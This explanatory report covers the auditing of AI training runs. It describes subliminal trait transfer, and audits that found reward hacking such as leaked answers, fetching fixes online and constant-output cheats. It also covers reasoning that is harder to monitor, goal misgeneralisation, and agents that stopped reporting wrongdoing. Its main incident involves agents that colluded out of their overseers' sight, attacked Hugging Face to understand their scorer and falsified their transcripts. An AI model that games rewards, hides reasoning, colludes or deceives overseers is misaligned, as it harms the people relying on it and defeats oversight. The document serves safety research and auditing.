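| Preference for one word | Similar words in the vocabulary | Unreliable, even when it correlates | Finds the word almost every time |
| Agreeing with false claims | Internal computation | Weak signal, no usable threshold | Detects a symptom but no word to remove |

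### How a valid check gives false assurance

In the digit classifier, a student with different starting weights has low coverage and learns nothing from the teacher. When Madl gave a language-model student a different base from its teacher's, coverage fell from 0.29 to 0.07, yet the preferred word transferred at least as strongly in all eight comparisons. An auditor who had reasonably concluded from the digit classifier that low coverage means safety would have approved all eight students. Separately trained language models organise their vocabularies in similar ways, so the preference can transfer without shared starting weights.

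A measure that correlates well with transfer can still mislead auditors. In Pythia-1B, coverage ranked a preference that transferred above one that didn't 94 per cent of the time. In a Qwen model, it did so 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Changing Pythia's starting weights changed the coverage score without reducing the transfer, so even in that model the transfer did not depend on what coverage measures.

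An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and trust the scan for unusually likely words where it doesn't work. The scan was nearly perfect at detecting single-word preferences, provided that Madl also had students without the trait for comparison. But it uses neutral prompts, on which behaviour that needs a trigger never appears, so an auditor who relied on that result might approve a model with a hidden trigger.

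A negative result is reassuring only when the check measures something the trait needs to spread. Madl has no way to predict which route an unknown trait will take, so an auditor cannot know in advance which check to use. The evidence for the three routes also varies in strength. The digit result comes from a large set of conditions, but the measurements of agreement use only about 20 facts. Madl deliberately planted nearly all the traits in the transfer experiments. In one exception, a student of the released model OLMo 2 picked up a small part of its teacher's raised preference for a word typical of assistants, although Madl had removed that word from the training data.

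### The dispute over LoRA

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be.

Researchers repeated the number experiment on open-weight models at many ranks. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened or vanished at much lower or higher ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. They saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

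The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The table shows how often a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves after training. Before training, the figure was 8.9 per cent.

| System prompt in training | LoRA rank | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 32 | 50.4% | 19.9% |
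| ChatGPT | 8 | 0.9% | 97.9% |

The bottom row should worry an auditor more than it reassures, because a fragile trait can also be easy to miss. The student mentioned wolves almost every time under the prompt it had trained with, but a test with Qwen's default prompt would have suggested that it disliked them.

Subliminal learning can occur without LoRA, so it is not merely a LoRA artefact. Neither the proof nor the digit experiment involves LoRA. Madl trained all the weights of language models and still found transfer, although those students mostly learned from full probabilities instead of sampled numbers. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Nief and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI does not disclose its method. Nief and colleagues' evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, in open-weight models, the transfer of animal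 preferences through sampled numbers depends heavily on the LoRA rank and the prompt.

In self-training, a developer who trains all the weights may face less risk from this form of the effect. But when a system learns from its own conversations, the formatting is usually the same in training and in use, which may raise the risk. Nief and colleagues found that, even with an empty system prompt, the standard markers that separate the turns of a conversation could be enough to activate a preference for owls or wolves.

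### Looking for a trait that nobody has named

An auditor can test the student for a suspected trait, but may test for the wrong one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how each teacher's trait changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 answers. A teacher that preferred emerald, for example, could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 75.3 per cent of 900 evaluations, the probability of some other answer rose by a larger factor than that of the teacher's preferred answer. A rare answer can increase by a large factor and still be rare, but Zhao and Zhong report that the pattern also holds in the final probabilities.

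Zhao and Zhong found such effects in five open models, including Llama 3.1, all trained with rank-8 LoRA. Small changes in probability may reveal an effect that counting how often an animal's name appears would miss. The statistics of the data can also help, since when two traits shifted a teacher's choice of numbers in similar ways, each tended to transfer to the other. Measuring these shifts requires the teacher's probabilities with and without the trait, which someone with only the finished dataset lacks.

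Some defences limit the transfer of traits during training. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limited how far the student model moved along a direction associated with the trait. This reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent with little effect on the main task, but the method requires measuring the trait first. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a general penalty on changes in the model's probabilities. The penalty worked better early in training than late, and making it stronger suppressed the trait but also impaired learning of the task.

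Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, removed the need to know the trait. Their method, STIFLE, has one teacher write several datasets on different subjects, then trains a separate copy of the base model on each. A trait of the teacher should change every copy's weights in much the same way, while useful skills should vary with the subject. If Δ̄ is the average weight change and S describes how the changes vary and covary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

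û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Suppose four datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 2, 6 and 6 along the direction of a skill. The averages are 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so the average movement points mostly along the skill's direction. The variances are 0.01 for the trait and 4 for the skill, and the two movements are uncorrelated. Dividing each average by the corresponding variance gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill.

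Egan and colleagues tested the method on ten kinds of data, including lists of minerals, answers to common-sense questions and summaries of news stories. They estimated the direction from nine kinds and applied it to a student trained on the tenth. Removing movement in that direction suppressed the animal preference and, at a suitable strength, preserved performance on the task. To find out what the direction meant, they applied the same correction at several times the strength needed to remove the trait. The student then mentioned the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a reader could identify the trait without already suspecting it.

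The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no unwanted trait, and a person has to work out whether it represents a trait or a harmless habit. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model with rank-8 LoRA, and they did not test traits that appear only under certain conditions. Their proof also assumes that the trait is unrelated to success on the tasks. This may hold for a preference for owls, but a habit of cheating that reinforcement learning has rewarded would probably be stronger on tasks where cheating leads to success. The calculation could then count part of the cheating as skill, so an auditor would still have to test for cheating directly.

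## Auditing a whole training run

Cheating often leaves traces in a transcript, which records the prompt, reasoning, actions, tool results and reward for one attempt. But a large training run produces far more transcripts than people can read. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training a family of language models on about 25,000 transcripts per step. A typical transcript was 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long, about the length of a novel.

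### How many transcripts to read

If a fault occurs in a share p of transcripts, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one example is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A random sample of 100 transcripts has an 87 per cent chance of including a fault that occurs in 2 per cent of transcripts, but only a 1 per cent chance of including one that occurs in 0.01 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, an auditor needs about 3/p transcripts, where p is the fraction that contain the fault. That is 150 transcripts for the common fault and 30,000 for the rare one. Thirty training steps of 25,000 transcripts each would contain about 75 examples of the rare fault, and the training algorithm would learn from all of them.

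By the same rule, if 100 random transcripts do not contain a particular fault, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that that fault occurs in less than about 3 per cent of the run.

All of this assumes that the reader recognises the fault every time it appears. If the reader notices only one example in ten, a fault in 2 per cent of transcripts is as hard to find as an obvious fault in 0.2 per cent of them. The chance of catching it by reading 100 transcripts drops from 87 to 18 per cent.

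### An audit of 147 environments

Programs can search every transcript and leave people to examine the suspicious ones. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of this kind. The researchers trained one language model to play every role in an organisation of up to nine cooperating agents. They used 147 environments, each of which supplies tasks, the tools for working on them and a grader. Every one to three days, they checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions.

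They extracted every tool result, reward and error from each session and ran four kinds of check. First, they looked for events that should never happen, such as a session with two final results. Second, they measured how many sessions crashed. Third, they searched for actions and outputs associated with cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files. Finally, they looked for clusters of identical scores and reconstructed the work from the three best sessions in each environment to see what it actually did.

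This last check can expose cheating that nobody has thought of. In one environment, the agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with the same score, 28.74. An interpreter that reported an error for every program would earn this score, which was 75 per cent of the best honest result. Someone who read only one of these transcripts might have mistaken it for an ordinary failed attempt.

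Zarov and colleagues confirmed every finding against the raw logs before acting on it. Over the whole run, they made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The table shows the main categories, which overlap.

| Fault | What happened | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Feedback or error messages revealed the answer, the rubric or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Crashed sessions | Technical limits or server failures ended the work | 49 |
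| Wrong grades and broken tasks | The reference answer was wrong, or no solution could pass | 34 |
| Constant answers | The same response to every case earned much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program that agents had to write from scratch passed the work to existing software | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | Agents could find the solution in the environment or online, or alter something the grader trusted | 14 |
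| Poor reward design | Extra tool calls raised the reward, or passive play earned as much as active play | 11 |
| Failures of a model judge | The judge timed out or gave no verdict | 11 |
| Stored answers | A program looked up the expected outputs instead of computing them | 2 |

When researchers blocked one way of getting the solution, the model often found another. In one set of coding tasks, they removed the published solutions from the projects' version history. A later audit found that in 24 of 66 sessions, the model had instead fetched the project's code or the fix from the internet. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. An auditor who had searched only for the original method would have thought that removing the solutions had worked.

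An environment that returns a grade of zero when it crashes can also distort training. Zarov and colleagues note that these false zeros are more common with some behaviours than others, so they are less likely to cancel out than scattered errors.

In an environment for betting on past cricket matches, the model's bets won 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for a well-calibrated market. This suggests that the model remembered some results from its earlier training text. This fault would be almost impossible to recognise in a single transcript and emerges only over many bets, because a remembered result and a good prediction can lead to the same bet.

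The audit is strong evidence that reading the graders' code is not enough, because many kinds of fault were first found in the transcripts. It is weaker evidence about how much harm the faults did, because the researchers counted the environments they fixed, not the false rewards the model had received. They also did not estimate how many faults their checks had missed. Even correct rewards would not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. The same model became less likely to report problems to people in two of three safety tests.

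### Screening before training

Xiaomi put more effort into finding faults before training began. For coding tasks with a reference solution, it checked that the relevant tests failed without the solution and passed with it, and that the results stayed the same over eight reruns. A coding agent then attempted each task four times. An auditing agent read the attempts, judged whether each solution was correct and compared its judgement with the reward. A disagreement suggested that the tests were too weak if the solution had been rewarded, or too strict if it had been rejected.

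Another agent searched the environments for ways to earn the reward without solving the task. It started with methods that Xiaomi had already seen and found many new ones. Xiaomi blocked these methods and repeated the search until the agent could no longer cheat in any environment. A failed search shows only that this attacker found nothing, as with the adversaries that attacked Go programs, so Xiaomi kept auditing transcripts during training.

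In most of the coding tasks, a grading model also compared attempts at the same task during training. When it confirmed that an attempt depended on a leaked or outside answer, it set the reward to zero. Xiaomi reports that the share of transcripts with confirmed cheating stayed below 2 per cent throughout training for both its models. In a step with 25,000 transcripts, 2 per cent would be 500.

Xiaomi measured this share itself, and the share leaves out any cheating the grader missed. The policy loses reward only for cheating the grader confirms, so a low share could mean the policy cheats less or that it cheats in ways the grader doesn't recognise. A monitor that is accurate before training may not stay accurate once its verdicts affect the reward, as the hidden-anchor audit found with model judges.

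People could tell these possibilities apart by examining a random sample of the transcripts that the grader had cleared. If they could reliably recognise cheating and found none in 300 transcripts, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the cleared transcripts involved cheating.

### Testing rewards by running the code

In programming tasks, auditors can often run the code to determine whether a reward was deserved. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. Each task comes with tests and a reference fix, the change the project adopted.

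Rajan asked a language model to write changes that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Some of the changes that passed did fix the bug, so Rajan compared each passing change with the reference fix, first by text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable only if a change passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference fix.

By this standard, 11 of the 49 tasks were hackable, or 22.4 per cent. The first version of the study, from June 2026, had reported 14, but three of those tasks had passed only with what was effectively the reference fix. The rate also depends on the attacker and on how much of the reference fix it can see:

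| Attacker | Different behaviour on any input | Different behaviour on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because two valid fixes can behave differently in cases the bug report doesn't cover. The last row is closest to training, where the policy would not normally be given the reference fix.

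These models had been asked to cheat. To find out how often tests had rewarded wrong fixes in practice, Rajan examined transcripts that other researchers had used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, and had kept because the final code passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the code changes that were not identical to the reference fix, and 169 of them (19.4 per cent) gave a different result from that fix on an input described in the bug report. A language model reviewed these 169 cases and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9 per cent of the 873). The share ranges from 6.4 to 10.5 per cent depending on how the verdicts of two reviewing models are combined, and no person checked those verdicts.

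If wrong fixes occur at a rate of 6.9 per cent, a random sample of 43 transcripts has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. But an auditor reading the sample might not recognise it. One rewarded change loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have, and the tests still passed. An auditor would probably have to run the code to notice such an error.

Rajan also found that repairs need the same scrutiny as rewards. A language model wrote new tests to block the wrong changes, but 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result also rejected the reference fix. In a separate run, a model judge reported that new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. The audit's own software also contained mistakes. In some runs, the new tests targeted 20 changes, 19 of which differed from those Rajan had verified.

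The repairs worked better once Rajan ran every new test and required it to accept the reference fix and reject the wrong one. In a larger search of the same training data, Rajan found 324 fixes that model reviewers confirmed were wrong, and produced a working test for 290 of them.

Looking for ways to cheat a grader can miss weaknesses in what it checks. Rajan gave an AI agent up to an hour per task to trick the graders of 61 scientific tasks, and it never succeeded. Rajan then corrupted the reference outputs for 40 tasks in known ways and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows in each table and the minimum value, so it accepted tables in which a program had replaced other results with "not a number".

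### Dating the start of exploitation

Once auditors find that a policy has been exploiting its reward, they need to know when the exploitation started, or developers may return to a saved version that has already learned to do it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to a model judge.

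One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge looked for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and added 0.5 to the reward if it found one. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four such biases on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias.

The researchers dated the start of exploitation using the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. If a fifth of all answers earned the 0.5 bonus, for example, the average would be 0.10. They placed the start where both measurements, averaged over five neighbouring steps, passed chosen thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, used the most common date as the reference and reported the range of dates as a measure of uncertainty.

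The reference dates ranged from step 68 to step 478. For self-praise in medical answers, the start fell between steps 460 and 466 under all 12 combinations. When the judge rewarded a particular structure in answers to another set of tasks, the dates ranged from step 301 to step 443. The policy adopted that structure gradually, so any single date would depend heavily on how the start is defined.

An auditor who compares only the first and last saved versions of a policy can be badly wrong about when it began to exploit the reward. In an exploratory trial, an AI agent did little more than this when it audited a run in which the policy had learned to overuse a rewarded word. The agent dated the start of the exploitation to step 631, the last step, but the reference date was step 116. Comparing the two versions could show that the exploitation began between them, but not at which step. A developer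 who trusted the agent's date might have gone back to step 600, nearly 500 steps after the exploitation began.

A person can find the date more accurately by measuring how common the feature is at widely spaced steps, then looking more closely at the period when it rises. If the share only ever increases, repeatedly halving the interval would narrow 631 steps to one in at most ten checks, though each check has its own sampling error.

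Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches in roughly this way. It saw the answers and their total rewards but not the separate bonus. Its dates were off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. A simpler monitor that judged 16 evenly spaced steps separately detected nothing in three of the runs.

An agent can date a problem accurately and still misidentify its cause. Another version of the agent dated the start of self-praise in the medical answers to within one step but attributed it to a formatting template. A developer who corrected only the formatting would have left the real fault in place. Each run also had only one added bias, while ordinary judges may have several that are hard to separate.

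### When written reasoning reveals less

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can help an auditor tell cheating from honest work. In several of Xiaomi's examples, the model wrote that it would look for an existing fix, then found one. But this evidence is only useful if models keep writing down the relevant reasoning.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to the passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

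OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models like Astra could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in seemingly unrelated text, and says that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

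A model can therefore misbehave less often and still be harder to audit. Suppose the model cheats in 1 per cent of sessions, its reasoning reveals the cheating in 90 per cent of those cases, and honest sessions never look suspicious. About one in 1,000 sessions with innocent-looking reasoning then involves cheating. If the reasoning reveals only 40 per cent of cases, the figure rises to about one in 166. An admission of cheating is still useful evidence, but auditors have less reason to trust a session just because its reasoning contains no admission.

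Outside experts were also worried about Astra's looped Transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several of them feared that other companies would take the design further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not think it necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

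Weaker evidence from written reasoning also matters for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers could make a similar argument for a training run. To support a claim that fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts involve cheating, they could present 300 random transcripts in which reviewers found none. But if reviewers recognise only half of all cheating, the developers would need about 600. They would therefore also have to measure how often reviewers miss cheating, and repeat the measurement when a new model writes less revealing reasoning.

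### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can do their own audits when developers publish enough data. Rajan could test the rewards behind SWE-agent-LM-32B because its training transcripts were public, and the first set of tests cost $45.88 in model use. Xiaomi has published a log of its training run and some environments with their graders, so others can look for faults in those graders.

Documentation can explain choices that the data alone does not reveal. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers publish a report on what a system is optimising and update it as the system changes. The idea first appeared in a policy paper summarised in *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*.

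A Reward Report has six sections: basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the technical implementation, evaluation, and maintenance. Developers have to explain how they constructed the reward, how they measure each part of it and what biases those measurements might have. They also describe known cases of reward hacking in similar systems and how their own system avoids them. A changelog records what they later changed and why.

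Some of the template's questions suit self-generated signals well. Developers have to say whether they filter or discard data, which would cover a data gate, and whether the data's sources have changed, which would cover a switch from human-written to model-written tasks. However, no question specifically covers how often the reward disagrees with an independent check, so a developer could describe a model judge in detail without giving its false-positive rate.

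Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for four systems, including the chatbot BlenderBot 3 and the game-playing system MuZero, and set up a public repository for more. They worked with BlenderBot 3's designers on its report. The examples show that the format can work for very different systems, but they don't show that developers have adopted it for their own training runs.

Companies also publish documents in response to regulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. It describes how OpenAI assesses and reduces catastrophic and systemic risks from its released models and, in some cases, from models it uses internally. Outsiders can learn from such a framework which risks a company says it assesses. To judge a particular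 training signal, they would also need to know its measured error rate, the size of the sample and who checked it.

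## Learned objectives that nobody checked

An auditor who has confirmed every reward in a training run still does not know what the system will pursue in situations that training did not cover. A system can learn the wrong objective in two ways. The signal may reward the wrong behaviour, as when tests accept code that does not fix the bug, and the system learns that behaviour. Or the signal may score every training attempt correctly, but the system learns a goal other than the intended one that would have earned the same rewards. Researchers call the second case goal misgeneralisation.

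*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system exploiting a faulty reward keeps scoring highly on it, whereas a system with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly once conditions change, because it is capably pursuing something else. An auditor can therefore expose goal misgeneralisation with the original scoring rule, but only under conditions where the learned goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour.

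### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in simple video games. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

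Every reward in training was correct. But "get the coin" and "go right" both earned a reward of 10 on all 100,000 training levels, so training provided no evidence about which goal the designers wanted.

When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and raising that percentage helped further. Even when no training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin had some influence on it.

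More variety was needed in another game, in which a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the mouse continued to rely on the cheese's location until the region was quite large.

In a third game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn such substitute goals when these are simpler than the real goal or, like the keys, provide more frequent signs of progress.

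Sometimes it isn't clear which goal counts as wrong. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. That choice is a mistake only if the designers cared more about shape than colour, and nothing in the training levels indicated which mattered more.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

After watching the CoinRun agent, the researchers hypothesized that its objective was to go right. An objective of going to the wall at the end would explain the same runs. To test which was correct, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right.

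The agent's value network gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference. An auditor who had examined only the value network would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues warn that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its value network had learned the right values.

They also propose a formal way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence, by comparing two explanations of a path. One is that an agent was heading for some goal. The other is that a simple device was reacting to whatever was in front of it. The probability of the path under the first explanation is:

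p(path | agent) = Σ p(path | goal) × prior(goal)

The sum covers every goal the agent might have. A policy has misgeneralised if its reward is low but its paths are more probable under this explanation than under the other.

The researchers tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The probability that an agent had produced a path was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a familiar route. The method can also rank possible goals, but someone has to list them first. On a grid, the list is every accessible square, but no such list exists for a language model. The researchers also acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in complex environments.

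### Why an average can hide the wrong goal

Training usually maximises the average reward over many levels. Suppose reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, one level in 1,000 has its coin away from the right-hand end, and an agent that always runs right still touches the coin on a fifth of those levels. An agent that seeks the coin averages 10, and one that runs right averages 9.992. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce either agent. KataGo's blind spots probably survived self-play for the same reason.

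*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximising average reward can produce misgeneralised goals. It proposes minimising the largest expected regret instead, where regret is the reward the best policy would have earned on a level minus the reward the agent earned. In the example, the agent that runs right has an average regret of 8 on the unusual levels, however rare they are, so its success on the other 999 does not offset the failure.

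The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is impossible under this objective. In practice, training can only approximate the objective by seeking out levels with high regret. In grid-world tests, agents trained on randomly varied levels learned wrong goals, while existing regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the policy required by the theory. These methods also need a source of levels that distinguish between the goals, so they cannot help if every available level has its coin on the right.

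### The difficulty of telling the two failures apart in language models

Researchers can move the coin in a game to test which goal an agent has learned, but with a language model they often cannot tell whether the reward was wrong or the model generalised badly from a correct one. InstructGPT, for example, competently answered questions that its developers had not intended it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses a conjecture that this happened because of goal misgeneralisation, not a fault in the reward.

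The paper calls this example speculative. The annotators who labelled the training data may instead have rewarded some of these answers directly, because OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first. To decide between these explanations, an auditor would need to see how the annotators compared answers to such questions.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A system that plans badly in a new situation may improve if it learns to predict the consequences of its actions more accurately. But if it also assigns high value to the wrong consequences, better predictions will help it bring them about. The paper therefore warns that measures that normally improve generalisation may be ineffective or harmful.

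### Agents that refused to do harm but stopped reporting it

Training can also change behaviour that the reward doesn't cover. Zarov and colleagues tested ten saved versions of their model, from step 50 to step 200 of training, running each version 30 times in each of three staged scenarios. In the first, the agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, their organisation wanted engineers to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack that would help them get credit for an unsolvable test task.

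| Scenario | Harmful action | Reports to people at step 50 | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | None of 2,400 agents took it | At least one concern filed in every run | In at most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign in every version | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined in any run | In 77% of runs | In 20% of runs at step 100, 0–3% from step 150 |

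An evaluation that counted only harmful actions would have found almost none in any version. In the cyberattack scenario, the agents kept recognising the problem long after they stopped reporting it. Until step 180, at least 97 per cent of runs included an agent that considered alerting the people in charge of the test, but this share fell to 70 per cent at step 200.

The drop in reporting is far too large to be chance. If none of 30 runs includes a report, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, but not 77 per cent. The results with the doctored report are less clear, since the difference between steps 50 and 200 is not statistically significant. They also depend heavily on which versions an auditor tests. Comparing steps 50 and 190 would have shown no change, but comparing steps 50 and 170 would have shown reporting fall by almost half.

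Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents became insular because training never rewarded them for reporting to anyone outside the organisation. They caution that they can't tell whether the collective reward was responsible, because they had no comparison model trained to work alone in the same environments. The organisations also trained under time limits, which may have discouraged anything that did not advance the task. In the last three versions of the cyberattack test, a different model controlled the agents applying the pressure, but reports had almost disappeared by then.

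This case fits neither failure neatly. The reward did not measure reporting, so there were no false rewards for staying silent. An auditor who only checked rewards for errors would have had no reason to look at this case.

### What investigators could establish about the attack on Hugging Face

The cyberattack scenario was based on a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

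The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another such group, also took part. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

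The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to solve as intended. They were trying to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", more than by stealing answers. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, reports that this was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. Some agents gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to their own tasks or obtaining resources that the group could share.

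The agents believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in an unintended way, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not set up this check. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers that would have passed. The attack depended on what they believed about the scoring code, so an auditor who read the code would have found nothing in it to explain the attack.

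A desire to score well does not explain everything either, because some agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information. The recruiting agents often looked for volunteers with little budget left, which had less to lose. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned task. They joined because they thought the group's research into cheating would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

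### How sure METR could be

METR had good reason to write "seemed", because three people spent just six days at OpenAI reviewing more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the report as describing these agents as having "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". Most of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Greenblatt estimates was itself responsible for roughly 5 per cent of the activity under investigation.

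Comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the online forum LessWrong highlight a case from the report in which an AI analyst described a deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators saw no specific evidence that either analyst had done this on purpose.

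The transcripts were not completely reliable because some agents had tried to falsify the record of their actions, and at least 96 contained false entries. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. According to METR, the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

A more basic problem was that the investigators could not run the internal model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Langosco and colleagues could test what their agent pursued by opening up the wall. A comparable test here would have been to tell the agents that nobody would check their transcripts and see whether they still tried to learn about the scorer. Without the model, METR had to infer its motives mainly from what the agents had written.

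OpenAI also excluded some questions from the investigation, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. METR's findings therefore don't show whether training had rewarded similar cheating or whether the model had generalised badly from correct rewards, and they don't connect the attack to any particular kind of training signal.

Several LessWrong readers objected that an investigation with such limits was not truly independent, especially as OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, although OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use. METR also acknowledges that it made some decisions about wording and redactions out of concern that companies might stop inviting outside investigators, but it stands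 by its claims.

### Planting an objective for auditors to find

Nobody can check METR's conclusion about motive against a known answer. To test whether audits work, researchers can plant an objective in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They say a model has an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including ones it did not encounter in training.

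The researchers began by inventing 52 mistakes for reward models to make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalising advice to see a doctor. A language model wrote articles, memos and research abstracts that described these mistakes as real. The researchers continued training Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents so that it would believe reward models made these mistakes. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first through examples and then through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that made those mistakes.

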